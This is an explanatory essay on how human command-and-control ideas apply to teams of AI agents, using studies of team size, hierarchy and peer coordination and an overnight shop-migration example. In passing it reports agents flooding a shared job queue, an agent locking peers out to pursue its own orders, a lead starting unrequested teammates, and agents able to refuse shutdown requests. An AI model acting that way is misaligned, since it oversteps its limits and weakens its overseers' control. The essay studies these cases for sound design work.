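# Command and control for teams of AI agents that coordinate without people

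## What command and control assumes about the people in it

Command and control is the set of arrangements by which someone with authority sets a group's aim, assigns its work, follows its progress and corrects it. The term comes from the armed forces. The U.S. Army doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines it as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over that commander's forces to carry out a mission. Emergency services and firms have their own versions, which firms usually call management. Until recently, every member of such a group was human. AI systems now divide up work, hand one another tasks and settle disagreements without people taking part, and whoever sets up a team of them has to decide which of the old arrangements to keep.

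*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper from U.S. Army researchers, describes command as deciding and giving orders with authority, and control as watching and steering what follows, through direction, feedback and the exchange of information. For example, ordering the evacuation of a building is command, while hearing by radio that the third floor is still full and changing the plan in response is control.

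### What command has to do

A list of command's functions is more useful than a definition for checking whether a team is under command at all. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) lists five: establishing intent (the goal), determining roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, monitoring the situation and the team's progress, and providing resources. It adds two that belong to leadership: inspiring people and winning their trust, and training them. A commander of AI agents largely doesn't need to perform these last two, because the company that built the AI model did most of the training before the team existed and there is no morale to keep up, but the first five remain.

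Each of the five can go wrong. A goal is incomplete without a position on risk, because members cannot tell what they may risk to reach it. Roles can overlap or leave a necessary job unassigned. Members may not understand or accept the limits. A change in the situation may go unnoticed for too long, and resources can run out halfway. Alberts and Hayes want analysts to grade command on points like these rather than on results alone, because incompetent command sometimes succeeds and excellent command sometimes fails. This applies to agents too, since a team that got through one night without damage may have been lucky.

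The two works disagree about who performs the functions. The U.S. Army treats command as personal, meaning that an individual commands, never a group or a headquarters. Alberts and Hayes allow several people to share the functions, or roles and a common purpose to emerge with no one in charge. Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates doing the work of command from being accountable for it. Forty agents might well sort out their own roles without a leader, but that would not settle who must explain the outcome to the customers.

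### Five arrangements that organisations rely on

A chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates along which orders travel. Each commander takes orders from the level above and gives orders to the level below, so for any task one can identify who ordered it and what gave that person the right to order it. Information can also travel outside the chain. The U.S. Army wants reports to pass between neighbouring units as well, and informally between people who know each other, partly because a second route is useful when the official one fails.

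Unity of command is the rule that each member takes orders from only one superior. According to FEMA's *Unity of Command*, a training page from the US federal disaster agency, the rule removes the confusion that conflicting directives cause. If one officer tells a firefighter to hold a door and another says to leave the building, the firefighter has to choose which officer to obey in the middle of a fire. Coalitions of several countries often cannot follow the rule because no one has authority over all the partners. Alberts and Hayes consider unity of purpose more realistic for coalitions, meaning that the partners work towards the same end without a common superior.

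Span of control is the number of subordinates one superior can direct properly. The U.S. Army quotes a British general, Sir Ian Hamilton, who put it at "three to six other brains", but sets no figure itself because a commander can closely supervise fewer units when events move fast. As the number grows, the commander eventually stops considering each unit separately and treats them all as one inflexible mass. The usual remedy is to group the units under a new level of leaders, but every order and report must then pass through that extra level.

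Orders by intent, which the Army calls mission command, tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave the method to them. The idea goes back to Prussian reformers who had seen their army lose to Napoleon and concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Intent is the purpose behind an order, stated so that the receiver can act well when the order does not fit the situation. It should be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. A subordinate follows the plan until it plainly no longer suits the circumstances, then considers whether departing from it would serve the commander's purpose and whether the gain is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation. If there is time, the subordinate reports before departing from the plan.

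In the manual's example, a letter of April 1864, General Grant told General Sherman which enemy army to break up and let him decide how, but asked to see a plan. Sherman's reply, dated six days later, restated the aim in his own words, so Grant could see that he had understood the order. The method requires competent subordinates and mutual trust between them and their commander. The Army also tells commanders to tighten control during any phase in which many units must coordinate their timing, such as the landing in an air assault.

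Accountability means that someone must answer for what the group does. A commander can delegate authority, which is the right to give orders or take certain actions, along with the permissions needed to use it, but the commander keeps the responsibility. A person holds every position in the chain of command, however long it is. The subordinate answers to the commander for how they use the delegated authority, and the commander answers to the next level up, and before the law, for everything the subordinate did with it.

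### Agents and teams of agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. It might read a file, run a program and use the result to choose its next step. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents, called subagents, and assembles the results. A delegation chain is the series of handovers from the principal, through one or more agents, to the agent that acts. A peer team is a group in which no agent has authority over the others. In machine-only coordination, agents divide work, exchange information and make joint decisions with no person taking part in the exchange. The term covers both teams led by an orchestrator and peer teams.

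Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, offers ordinary users a version of this as an experimental feature. According to the feature's guide, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, one running copy of the AI acts as team lead, creating tasks, starting teammates and assembling their work. The teammates write to one another directly and take the next free task from a shared list, and a lock on the list keeps two of them from claiming the same task. Such teams are usually small, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) used 45 agents with identical instructions to search fifteen open-source projects for security flaws. The agents coordinated through a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on which findings were new and valid.

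The likeness to a human organisation is deliberate. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) compares layered teams of agents to a human chain of command. It cites the Contract Net Protocol of 1980 as a classic pattern, in which a manager agent announces a task, collects bids from other agents and gives the work to the best bidder.

A familiar label, such as "lead" or "approval", is poor evidence that a system performs the function the label names. A Claude Code user can instruct any teammate without going through the lead, so a teammate may have two superiors, which unity of command forbids. A teammate that has to plan before it acts sends its plan to the lead, but the software approves it as soon as the request arrives, so the log would show an approved plan that neither the lead nor anyone else had examined. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through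 the normal permission checks.

### A shop that moves overnight

Suppose an online shop has to move to a new data centre between midnight and six in the morning. Forty agents will do the work, and one on-call engineer will be asleep but can be woken by phone. The principal is the company that owns the shop. The agents must copy the customer accounts, order history and payment records. They must also install the programs that run the catalogue, basket and checkout, and test that everything works together. Then they switch customers over to the new site and erase the old copies.

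The agents can do much of the copying in parallel, with little need to consult each other. The switch, like the landing in an air assault, needs all of them at once, because a checkout at the new site that still looks up orders at the old one will charge customers for goods that never ship. The erasure cannot be undone.

All five functions of command apply concretely here. The intent might be that every customer finds their account and orders intact in the morning, that no customer's data has reached an outsider, and that a late opening is better than a lost order. The last clause states the position on risk. Without it, a team that knew only the deadline might skip the slow checks to meet it. Each program and each database needs an agent responsible for it. The limits would include a ban on erasing anything until the tests have passed. Someone has to notice if the payment records are running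 an hour behind at two o'clock. The main resource is the data link between the two centres, which all forty agents share.

By Hamilton's upper figure, forty human technicians would need seven team leaders. That is one too many for a single chief, so there would have to be another level between the chief and the team leaders. The shop has one engineer. Most decisions that would have gone to those leaders must either stay among the agents or be escalated, meaning that an agent stops and hands the decision to a person, in this case by waking the engineer.

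### Six assumptions about the members

How much of human command and control would work for the forty agents depends on what it requires of its members. The U.S. Army explicitly builds its approach around people. It calls war "a human endeavor", tells commanders to base their systems on human characteristics more than on equipment, and holds that command depends on "actions only human beings can perform". McDowell and colleagues suggest that many staff habits in a headquarters, such as repeating things, saying them in several forms and paraphrasing, evolved so that people under stress would understand and trust each other. They warn that attempts to bring in new technology often replace these habits. Their argument is a proposal and concerns mixed teams of people and machines, but it is a good reason to look for the human trait behind each arrangement before copying it.

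The Army states some of these traits outright. Others nobody wrote down, because no army ever had a soldier it could duplicate. Whoever relies on the five arrangements takes the following for granted:

1. Members are slow enough for a superior to follow and correct them.
2. Members differ, so they seldom all make the same mistake at once.
3. Members remember their orders, their colleagues and what happened last time.
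4. Members can suffer punishment or lose their reputation.
5. Nobody can copy a member.
6. Members may object to an order.

Agents clearly don't act as slowly as people do. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity, and they soon flooded it using small programs that each requested a place thirty times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A supervisor who checked every ten minutes would have missed 18,000 requests from each program between checks. If the agents in the shop used the data link that way, they could stall the move well before the engineer could intervene.

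Agents that share a model and instructions differ little from one another. When thirty agents on the same model started building a game together, eighteen gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". That clash was trivial, but it would be serious if many agents misread a customer database in the same way. A correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, instructions or surroundings. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than these thirty did, because their histories will differ and they will not all run on one company's model, but still less than people would. The shop's forty agents all run on one company's model with the same instructions, so their risk of correlated failure is high.

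Sameness can also be useful. McDowell and colleagues recount that the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke deliberately developed interchangeable officers who could predict one another's actions when they couldn't communicate. Agents might do the same when messages fail. Moltke wanted officers who thought alike but stood on different parts of the field and saw different things, and a designer can at least try to give agents different positions and information.

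Agents have limited memory. An agent works from its context window, the text that its model can take in at one time. Anthropic notes that a new teammate in Claude Code receives the project's standing instructions and a starting brief from the lead, but none of the lead's earlier conversation. After a break, the lead may write to teammates that no longer exist. Human organisations also lose knowledge when people leave, and the U.S. Army tries to keep units together for that reason, since it believes trust grows out of shared experience. Agents lose knowledge routinely, so written records have to make up for it. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes how the company writes its documents and meeting notes so that agents can find them. If an agent working on the shop's move finds a faulty table at one in the morning, an agent that joins at three will know about it only if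 the first wrote it down where the second looks.

Punishment and reputation do not carry over reliably to agents. The Army regards the legal power to enforce orders as one thing that sets commanders apart from other managers. An agent has no rank or salary to take away, and Anthropic observes that agents come to a market with "no reputation to lose". The engineer can withdraw an agent's permissions or stop it altogether, which prevents further damage but may not work as a deterrent. Accountability therefore has to rest on the people who set up the team and let it run. Claude Code has a similar rule. The software notifies an agent when a message comes from another agent rather than the user, and no teammate can give consent on the user's behalf.

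Anyone running an agent can duplicate it or give it a new job at will, so the assumption that members cannot be copied fails completely. If a worker breaks down at four in the morning, a replacement is ready at once. But easy copying also removes a limit on growth that human organisations hardly notice. Hiring takes time, money and somebody's signature, whereas in Claude Code, once the team feature is on, the lead can start teammates that the user never asked for, without the user's confirmation. The orchestrator of the move might begin the night with forty agents and end it with seventy. Copies also make poor second opinions. If ten duplicates of one agent agree that the old data is safe to erase, the engineer has learned little more than from the first.

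Objection is the hardest of the six to judge. The U.S. Army wants subordinates to voice ideas that contradict their superiors', and it relies on them to notice when an order has stopped making sense. A Claude Code teammate can refuse the lead's request to shut down and explain why. That would help if the lead were about to interrupt the copying of a database, but not if the lead had good reason to stop the teammate. The user can still stop it directly. It is less clear whether agents object at the right moment. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible orders for the same piece of software, in some runs the agents ended up explaining the conflict to one another and asking for a person to step in. In others, one agent locked the rest out and carried on with its orders. The outcome varied with the model and from run to run, so whoever sets up the shop's team can hope that an agent will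 object to a bad order but should not rely on that to keep the customer data safe.

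## Deciding whether a team of agents is worth having

The plan for the online shop's move assumed forty agents, but one agent might do the job just as well. Each extra agent adds orders to give, reports to read and another chance that two agents undo each other's work. In return, supporters of machine-only coordination expect faster results, searches in many places at once, specialised agents and no waiting for a person.

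Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) supports the case for teams with figures from Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which several agents research a question together. In Anthropic's internal test, the team beat a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%, and working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The team also used 3.75 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that users pay for. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to those extra tokens. The models are old now, but when a team does better than a single agent, it is still necessary to ask whether the teamwork or the extra spending produced the improvement.

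### Teamwork or more computation

A single agent can also spend more tokens, either by thinking for longer or by answering the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten one quick answer from a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single agent could answer repeatedly.

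One of the nine studies shows how this happens. Five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, compared with an average of 67.0% for single answers. But a majority vote among five answers, taken before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate lowered the group's accuracy by about three points.

If all the agents start from the same text, their messages cannot contain any evidence that the text lacks. Discussion may still help them use the text better, but so may further thinking. Messages can add evidence only when agents hold different pieces of it. Suppose three agents each know one number, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum of all three is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can work it out. Even then, they have to share their pieces and use them properly. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, debating agents that each held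 part of the evidence did worse than random guessing among four options.

Splitting up the evidence can also lose information, as Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, the messages a team produces from everything a single agent can see may contain less information about the right answer than the original material, but never more. Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, and gave each team the same number of thinking tokens as a single agent. The single agent did best, or as well as the best team, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning.

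The theorem compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but real models do not use a long or cluttered context that well. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the context is long or cluttered. This is a good reason for the shop to consider a team, because one agent would probably struggle to keep track of the customer accounts, order history and payment records at once. However, dividing material between agents usually makes them perform worse. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measured the loss from splitting information between two agents, across 32 tasks and 11 models. It traced the loss to how the agents conversed rather than to weak reasoning, and a single change to their instructions recovered part of it.

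### How many agents make the work faster

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much time parallel work can save. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest has to be done in order, the job goes at most 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as it would with one worker. If p is 90%, the job can't go more than ten times as fast, however many workers there are.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of up to five agents. Each team had a programming job of twenty pieces, and the researchers varied how many pieces depended on earlier ones. When they assigned the pieces in advance, the median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own pieces, the median run was only 0.88 times as fast, because agents overwrote each other's files and started pieces too early.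 On the most sequential jobs, teams with assigned pieces ran about 13% faster but used almost six times the tokens.

Amdahl's law leaves out the time that coordination takes. Consider an invented job with 10 hours of work that must happen in order and 90 hours that agents can divide evenly, where each member adds 0.1 hour of coordination to the whole job. A team of n agents then needs

T(n) = 10 + 90/n + 0.1n hours.

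| Agents | Work in order | Divided work | Coordination | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 4.5 | 2 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 20.9 |

A team is fastest at the size where one more agent would save as much time as it adds. That happens when 90/n² equals 0.1, so the fastest team has 30 agents, and a team of 100 is slower than a team of 10.

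The fastest team is also rarely the best value. If every member takes part in all the coordination, thirty agents spend 3 hours each on it, or 90 agent-hours in total, as much as they spend on the divisible work. Twenty agents spend 40 agent-hours on coordination and finish only half an hour later.

The result depends heavily on how coordination time grows with team size. In software engineering, Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late project makes it later, partly because a group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. By the same formula, forty agents form 780 pairs. If each pair in the invented job needed 0.1 hour to coordinate, and only one pair could do so at a time, the fastest team would have only ten agents and would take 23.5 hours.

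Measurements don't show a single best team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents building web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents. Total token use still rose with every increase in team size, and a low average per agent doesn't show that the job finished sooner or that the result was better, so the finding doesn't establish eight as the right size.

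The time people take also belongs in this calculation. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement as the part of a job that must be done in sequence, while agents divide up the routine work. If a tenth of the work needs a person, even unlimited agents cannot make the job more than ten times as fast. This result comes from a model and simulations, not measurements, but it explains why cutting out the person is so tempting. If waking the shop's engineer takes fifteen minutes each time, eight calls use up two of the six hours. Leaving those decisions to agents helps only if they decide about as well as the engineer would. Waiting fifteen minutes for the engineer is still worthwhile before erasing the old data.

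### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's search for security flaws, in which 45 agents shared a forum, seems at first to show that coordination is worthwhile. The team, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently on separate parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore found nearly thirteen times as many flaws with about four times as many tokens.

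However, Anthropic had told the independent agents to look only in the core code of each project, while the team could look anywhere. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core. Within the core, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. The team had both a forum and a free choice of where to search, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the extra finds. A third group with the free choice but no forum would have helped separate their effects.

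Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The independent agents found nine that the team missed, so someone who wants as many flaws as possible has reason to run both. Unlike the independent agents, the team's members built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that this sort of coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search.

Flaw-hunting also tolerates mistakes, since an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic also tested work in which agents depend on one another, giving groups of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a computer game. With two older models, the share of proposed changes that reached the common version fell steeply as the groups grew. Eighty agents on Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and completed few of them. Agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly because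 they hardly touched one another's files. Only agents on Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted, and the games were poor in every case.

### One agent in several roles

Designers often give the members of a team different jobs, such as planner, programmer and reviewer. In most such teams, the specialists are the same model with different instructions, so a single agent can try to fill all the roles. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Xu et al., 2026) tested this on programming, mathematics, question answering and planning. In the tests, one agent went through the roles of workflows designed for several agents, one after another in a single conversation.

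The single agent roughly matched the teams. With one set of automatically designed workflows, it scored 91.1% on a programming test against the team's 90.1%, but 68.4 against 72.1 on questions that combine several documents. Answering those questions cost an estimated $0.53 with the single agent, down from $1.44 with the team. Much of the saving comes from the single agent storing and reusing its processing of text it has already read, whereas separate agents each process the shared text again. With a second, more compact set of workflows, the single agent equalled or slightly beat the team on all six main tests.

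These experiments used small models that are now old, and the cost figures assume ideal reuse. But the reasoning also applies to newer models. If every role uses the same model and sees the same history, a separate agent for each role adds no ability. However, one agent that takes the roles in turn can't work on them in parallel or replace a team that mixes different models. For the shop, whose agents all run on one model, a "database specialist" is worth having if it works while the others work or keeps a large body of material out of their contexts, but not for its title alone.

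### Which kinds of task gain

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It compares a single agent with four forms of team, some with an orchestrator and some without, across nine models and six sets of tasks. All 260 configurations had matched tools, instructions and computing budgets. On average, teams lowered the success rate by 0.3%, but the effect varied greatly between tasks.

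| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, from worst form to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work with many tools | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, a single agent went through its sources one at a time and covered too few. A team could split regulatory news, company filings and business operations among three agents, and an orchestrator combined their findings. In the crafting game, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the stone into place and made the object. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already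 see, and a third to craft the object. Only the crafting needed to be done separately, and the messages used up budget that the agents needed for thinking.

A single agent's success rate is another guide. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because the overhead of coordination then outweighs the remaining room for improvement. They regard this as their most robust result, but it isn't a general limit on teams. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 alone and 93.3 as a team, according to figures from Anthropic that R&D World (2026) collected. The figures don't include token counts, so the gain may come from extra computation. A principal can therefore use the 45% rule to judge when a fixed budget is better spent on one agent, but may still want the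 team if they can spend more.

The results have other limits. The models date from 2025, no team had more than nine agents, and for software repair and command-line work each configuration faced only twenty tasks. Every team also had a single aim. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) found in four settings that teams in which each agent served a different person did worse than one agent acting for everybody.

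### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A result from September 2026 lies far outside that range. OpenAI used a team of agents to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, by showing that the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents ran at once and reached an answer 88 hours after the first ones started. If all 10,000 ran throughout, a single agent would need about a century to work the same number of hours. The work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

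The problem suited a large team because nobody knew in advance which approach would work, and one success would make up for thousands of failures. A computer could also check the proof step by step, so no one had to rely on the agents' agreement that it was right. That check took another 17 hours.

OpenAI's staff directed the effort as a whole, while the agents coordinated among themselves within each group. The staff asked some groups to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved agents over from other questions. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the groups' best ideas, and passed these on to other groups.

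OpenAI's account shows that a team this large can produce a first-rate result, but not that the task needed 10,000 agents or that they needed to communicate. OpenAI reports no run with fewer agents, or with the same number working separately, and it switched to an improved version of the model partway through.

### Choosing for the task at hand

A single agent is the sensible choice when each step depends on the one before, the material fits into one context window, and the agent already succeeds most of the time. It is also the easiest to supervise, because there is only one record to read.

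Independent agents suit work that splits into pieces they don't need to discuss. They also suit hard problems where many attempts help and a reliable check can pick out a good one. If two agents never need each other's findings, a channel between them mostly adds overhead.

A coordinating team is worth having when its members hold different evidence about the same question, or when one agent's discovery should change what the others do next. The gain has to outweigh the extra tokens and the errors that pass between members. A fair test gives a single agent, or several independent ones, at least as large a budget as the team, so that extra spending alone can't explain any advantage the team shows.

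The shop's move contains all three kinds of work. Agents can copy separate databases independently, but the data link limits how many are useful, since adding agents doesn't speed up the copying once the link is full. Agents testing the new site need to coordinate, because a failure at the checkout may start in the order history, where another agent is working. The erasure is a short sequence that one agent can carry out once the engineer has approved it. Forty agents may therefore be reasonable for the copying but far too many for the tests. The company can find out beforehand by rehearsing with teams of different sizes on a small copy of the shop.

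## Choosing between a hierarchy, peers and a fixed order

A company that uses a team of agents must choose who divides the work, who checks it and who makes the final decisions. Human organisations usually give all three jobs to a superior. A company has more options with agents, because changing how they are organised may only require new instructions.

### Four ways to command a swarm

Military planners faced this choice early with robots. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four forms of command for large groups of drones or vehicles.

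Under central control, every robot reports to one planner, which assigns each robot a task. In the online shop's move, one orchestrator would read forty reports and issue forty assignments.

Under hierarchical control, squad-level agents direct the robots and take orders from the level above. The shop might put one agent in charge of the databases, another of the programs and a third of the tests, with an orchestrator directing all three. Researchers on AI agents use "hierarchy" more loosely, for any team with a superior.

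In coordination by consensus, the robots talk to one another and choose a plan by vote or auction. The shop's agents could bid for databases, with the least busy agent taking the next one.

Emergent coordination needs no messages. Each robot reacts to what the others do, as birds do in a flock, or to changes they make in their surroundings, as termites do when they build. Forty agents copying data over the same link could share it without messaging each other if each one slowed down whenever the link was busy.

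Central and hierarchical control reach a good enough plan quickly, but they need plenty of bandwidth to the centre, and a detailed plan can break when the situation changes. Voting and auctions need less bandwidth. A swarm with no centre reacts fast, and an enemy can't cripple or hijack all of it at once, but its commander can't predict exactly what it will do. Scharre gives the example of the 1944 airborne drop over Normandy, which scattered the paratroopers and wrecked the Allied plan. Small groups acting on simple guidance then turned up all around the German formations, and the Germans found them nearly impossible to counter.

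The bottleneck for agents in a data centre is the orchestrator's context window, which has to hold every agent's reports, and rarely bandwidth. Emergent coordination is also riskier for agents than for termites if the agents all run on one model. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had no leader, and they all reacted to their surroundings in the same way.

Scharre expects commanders to mix these forms, using different ones for different levels, decisions and phases of an operation. Moore adds that authority and information can follow different routes, so a team can have a single superior and still let its members talk freely to one another. A leader can also be temporary. For example, self-driving cars might choose one to coordinate a convoy and then go back to driving individually.

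### A fixed order with free roles

AI agents make a fifth form practical, in which the designer sets the order in which agents work. Each agent reads what the earlier ones have finished, then chooses its own role or declines to contribute. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compares this to a sports draft, in which each team picks knowing all the earlier picks. People would find it hard to work this way, because few can be a lawyer on one task and a network engineer on the next.

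Dochkina compared the fixed order with three alternatives. In the first, a coordinator read the task, gave every other agent a role and left them to work in parallel. In the second, the agents announced their intended roles, read one another's announcements and then chose. In the third, full autonomy, all the agents chose their roles at the same time, guided only by a record of roles from earlier tasks. An AI judge scored the results from 0.25 to 1.

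| Form | Pilot: 8 agents on GPT-4.1-mini | Later test: 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, free roles | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Announce, then decide | 0.510 | – |
| Full autonomy | 0.503 | – |

The fixed order beat full autonomy by 44% in the pilot, which used a small model, and beat the coordinator by 14% in the later test. With two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, it beat the coordinator by about 12%. The judge gave one to four points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, so a score of 0.875 means 14 points out of 16 and 0.767 means a little over 12.

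These figures don't fully support the title's advice to drop the hierarchy. In the pilot, the coordinator did clearly better than both forms in which agents chose simultaneously. Dochkina attributes this to fully autonomous agents taking the same roles because they couldn't see what the others were doing.

The fixed order also had an advantage unrelated to authority, because it was the only arrangement in which agents saw one another's finished work on the task. The coordinator planned once, before any agent had produced anything. A fairer comparison would use a coordinator that assigns one role at a time and reads each result before assigning the next. Without that comparison, the experiment is at least as strong evidence for showing agents finished work as it is for removing the coordinator.

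In a separate test with eight agents, teams on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher when they chose their own roles than when Dochkina assigned them, while teams on GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower. Claude agents declined to take part 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 agents 0.8%, which Dochkina interprets as a difference in how well the models judge their own competence. But GLM-5 teams did better in the fixed order than under the coordinator, so a weaker model may be able to choose a sensible role once it can see what is missing.

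All the tasks were synthetic. A typical one asked for a plan to move a company to stricter network security, and nobody carried out the plans. Only AI judges graded the answers, and Dochkina acknowledges that they may prefer wordy ones.

Working in sequence is also slow. If forty agents took five minutes each, one round would use 3 hours and 20 minutes of the shop's six-hour night. Dochkina suggests, but has not yet tested, letting agents work in groups, each of which reads everything the earlier groups produced. Four groups of ten would need only twenty minutes, but agents within a group could again duplicate one another's work.

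### Who divides the work

Software companies have tried both peers and planners on large programming projects. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, began with equal agents that used locks to claim their work. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because most of them were waiting for locks, and some failed while still holding one. Cursor then let agents read freely and rejected an edit only if the material had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem from beginning to end.

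Cursor responded by separating planners from workers. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes the resulting system. Planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. Hundreds of agents working at once wrote more than a million lines of code.

Peers did much better in an experiment by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system.

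The team had no orchestrator. According to InfoQ (2026), an agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version control software forced the second to choose another. Agents mostly took the "next most obvious" problem.

Locks alone can't explain the difference, since both teams used them. The nature of the work may explain it better. A compiler either translates a test program correctly or it doesn't, and Carlini put effort into good tests. The agents could use each failed test to decide what to do next, and they knew they had fixed the problem when the test passed. A project without such tests needs someone to decide which hard problem matters and make an agent responsible for it. The two projects also differed in other ways, so this is a reasonable guess rather than a measured effect.

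Naming a leader may achieve little. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the agents were instructed in one version to form teams, in another to form specific teams for programming, art and play-testing, and in a third to take assignments from one agent appointed chief executive. The choice of instructions made little difference. Agents on two of the newer models hardly shared code, which left a chief executive little to coordinate. But every team failed at the task, so the experiment is a poor test of which structure is best.

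### Who checks the work

A superior can also send work back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested this power almost in isolation. The teams in the study wrote business reports on 43 gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. A researcher gathered the facts, an analyst looked for patterns, a writer drafted the report and a critic reviewed it. A fifth agent, the manager, passed the work along.

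Two teams with the same models in the same roles each wrote a report on every laptop. The manager in one team could only comment, while the manager in the other could order an agent to redo its work, up to twice per report. Five AI judges rated the reports from 1 to 5.

The manager's power to send work back made the reports slightly less useful, with an average score of 4.62, compared with 4.72 without it. The average gap was 0.42 times the typical variation in the gap from one laptop to another (d = 0.42). Teams whose manager had this power also used 51.5% more tokens and took about a third longer.

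The loss arose during revision. The writer's first draft was no vaguer than the report from the other team. When ordered to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and added words such as "may" and "could". None of the 34 revisions was a substantial rewrite, and one draft came back unchanged. The finished reports were about the same length in both teams, but those written under the stronger manager contained 53% more hedging words. In the eleven cases where the manager never used its power, Agachan and colleagues found no measurable harm.

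This is the cleanest of the experiments on structure, but the managers differed in more than their power. The stronger one read the whole record after every step, while the weaker one read only the latest piece of work. The members of the team without a strong manager also had fixed roles and worked in a fixed order, so the experiment compares two fixed-order teams rather than a hierarchy and a group of free peers.

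The result on quality also depends on the AI judges. When two people compared 20 pairs of reports, one preferred the report from the team with the weaker manager in 14 of 20 cases, and the other in only 7 of 19. Hedging may be an improvement where the evidence is thin. The shop's engineer would rather read that the payment records "may be incomplete" than read a confident statement that turns out to be false. The finding that the writers softened their drafts instead of rethinking them is more reliable because it comes from comparing the texts, not from the judges' ratings.

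A manager that can refuse requests has a related problem. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small vending business that an agent named Claudius ran in the company's offices. Claudius gave away too much, so Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash, the chief executive, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the business the entire sale. Anthropic concluded that the business may have begun to make money despite Cash.

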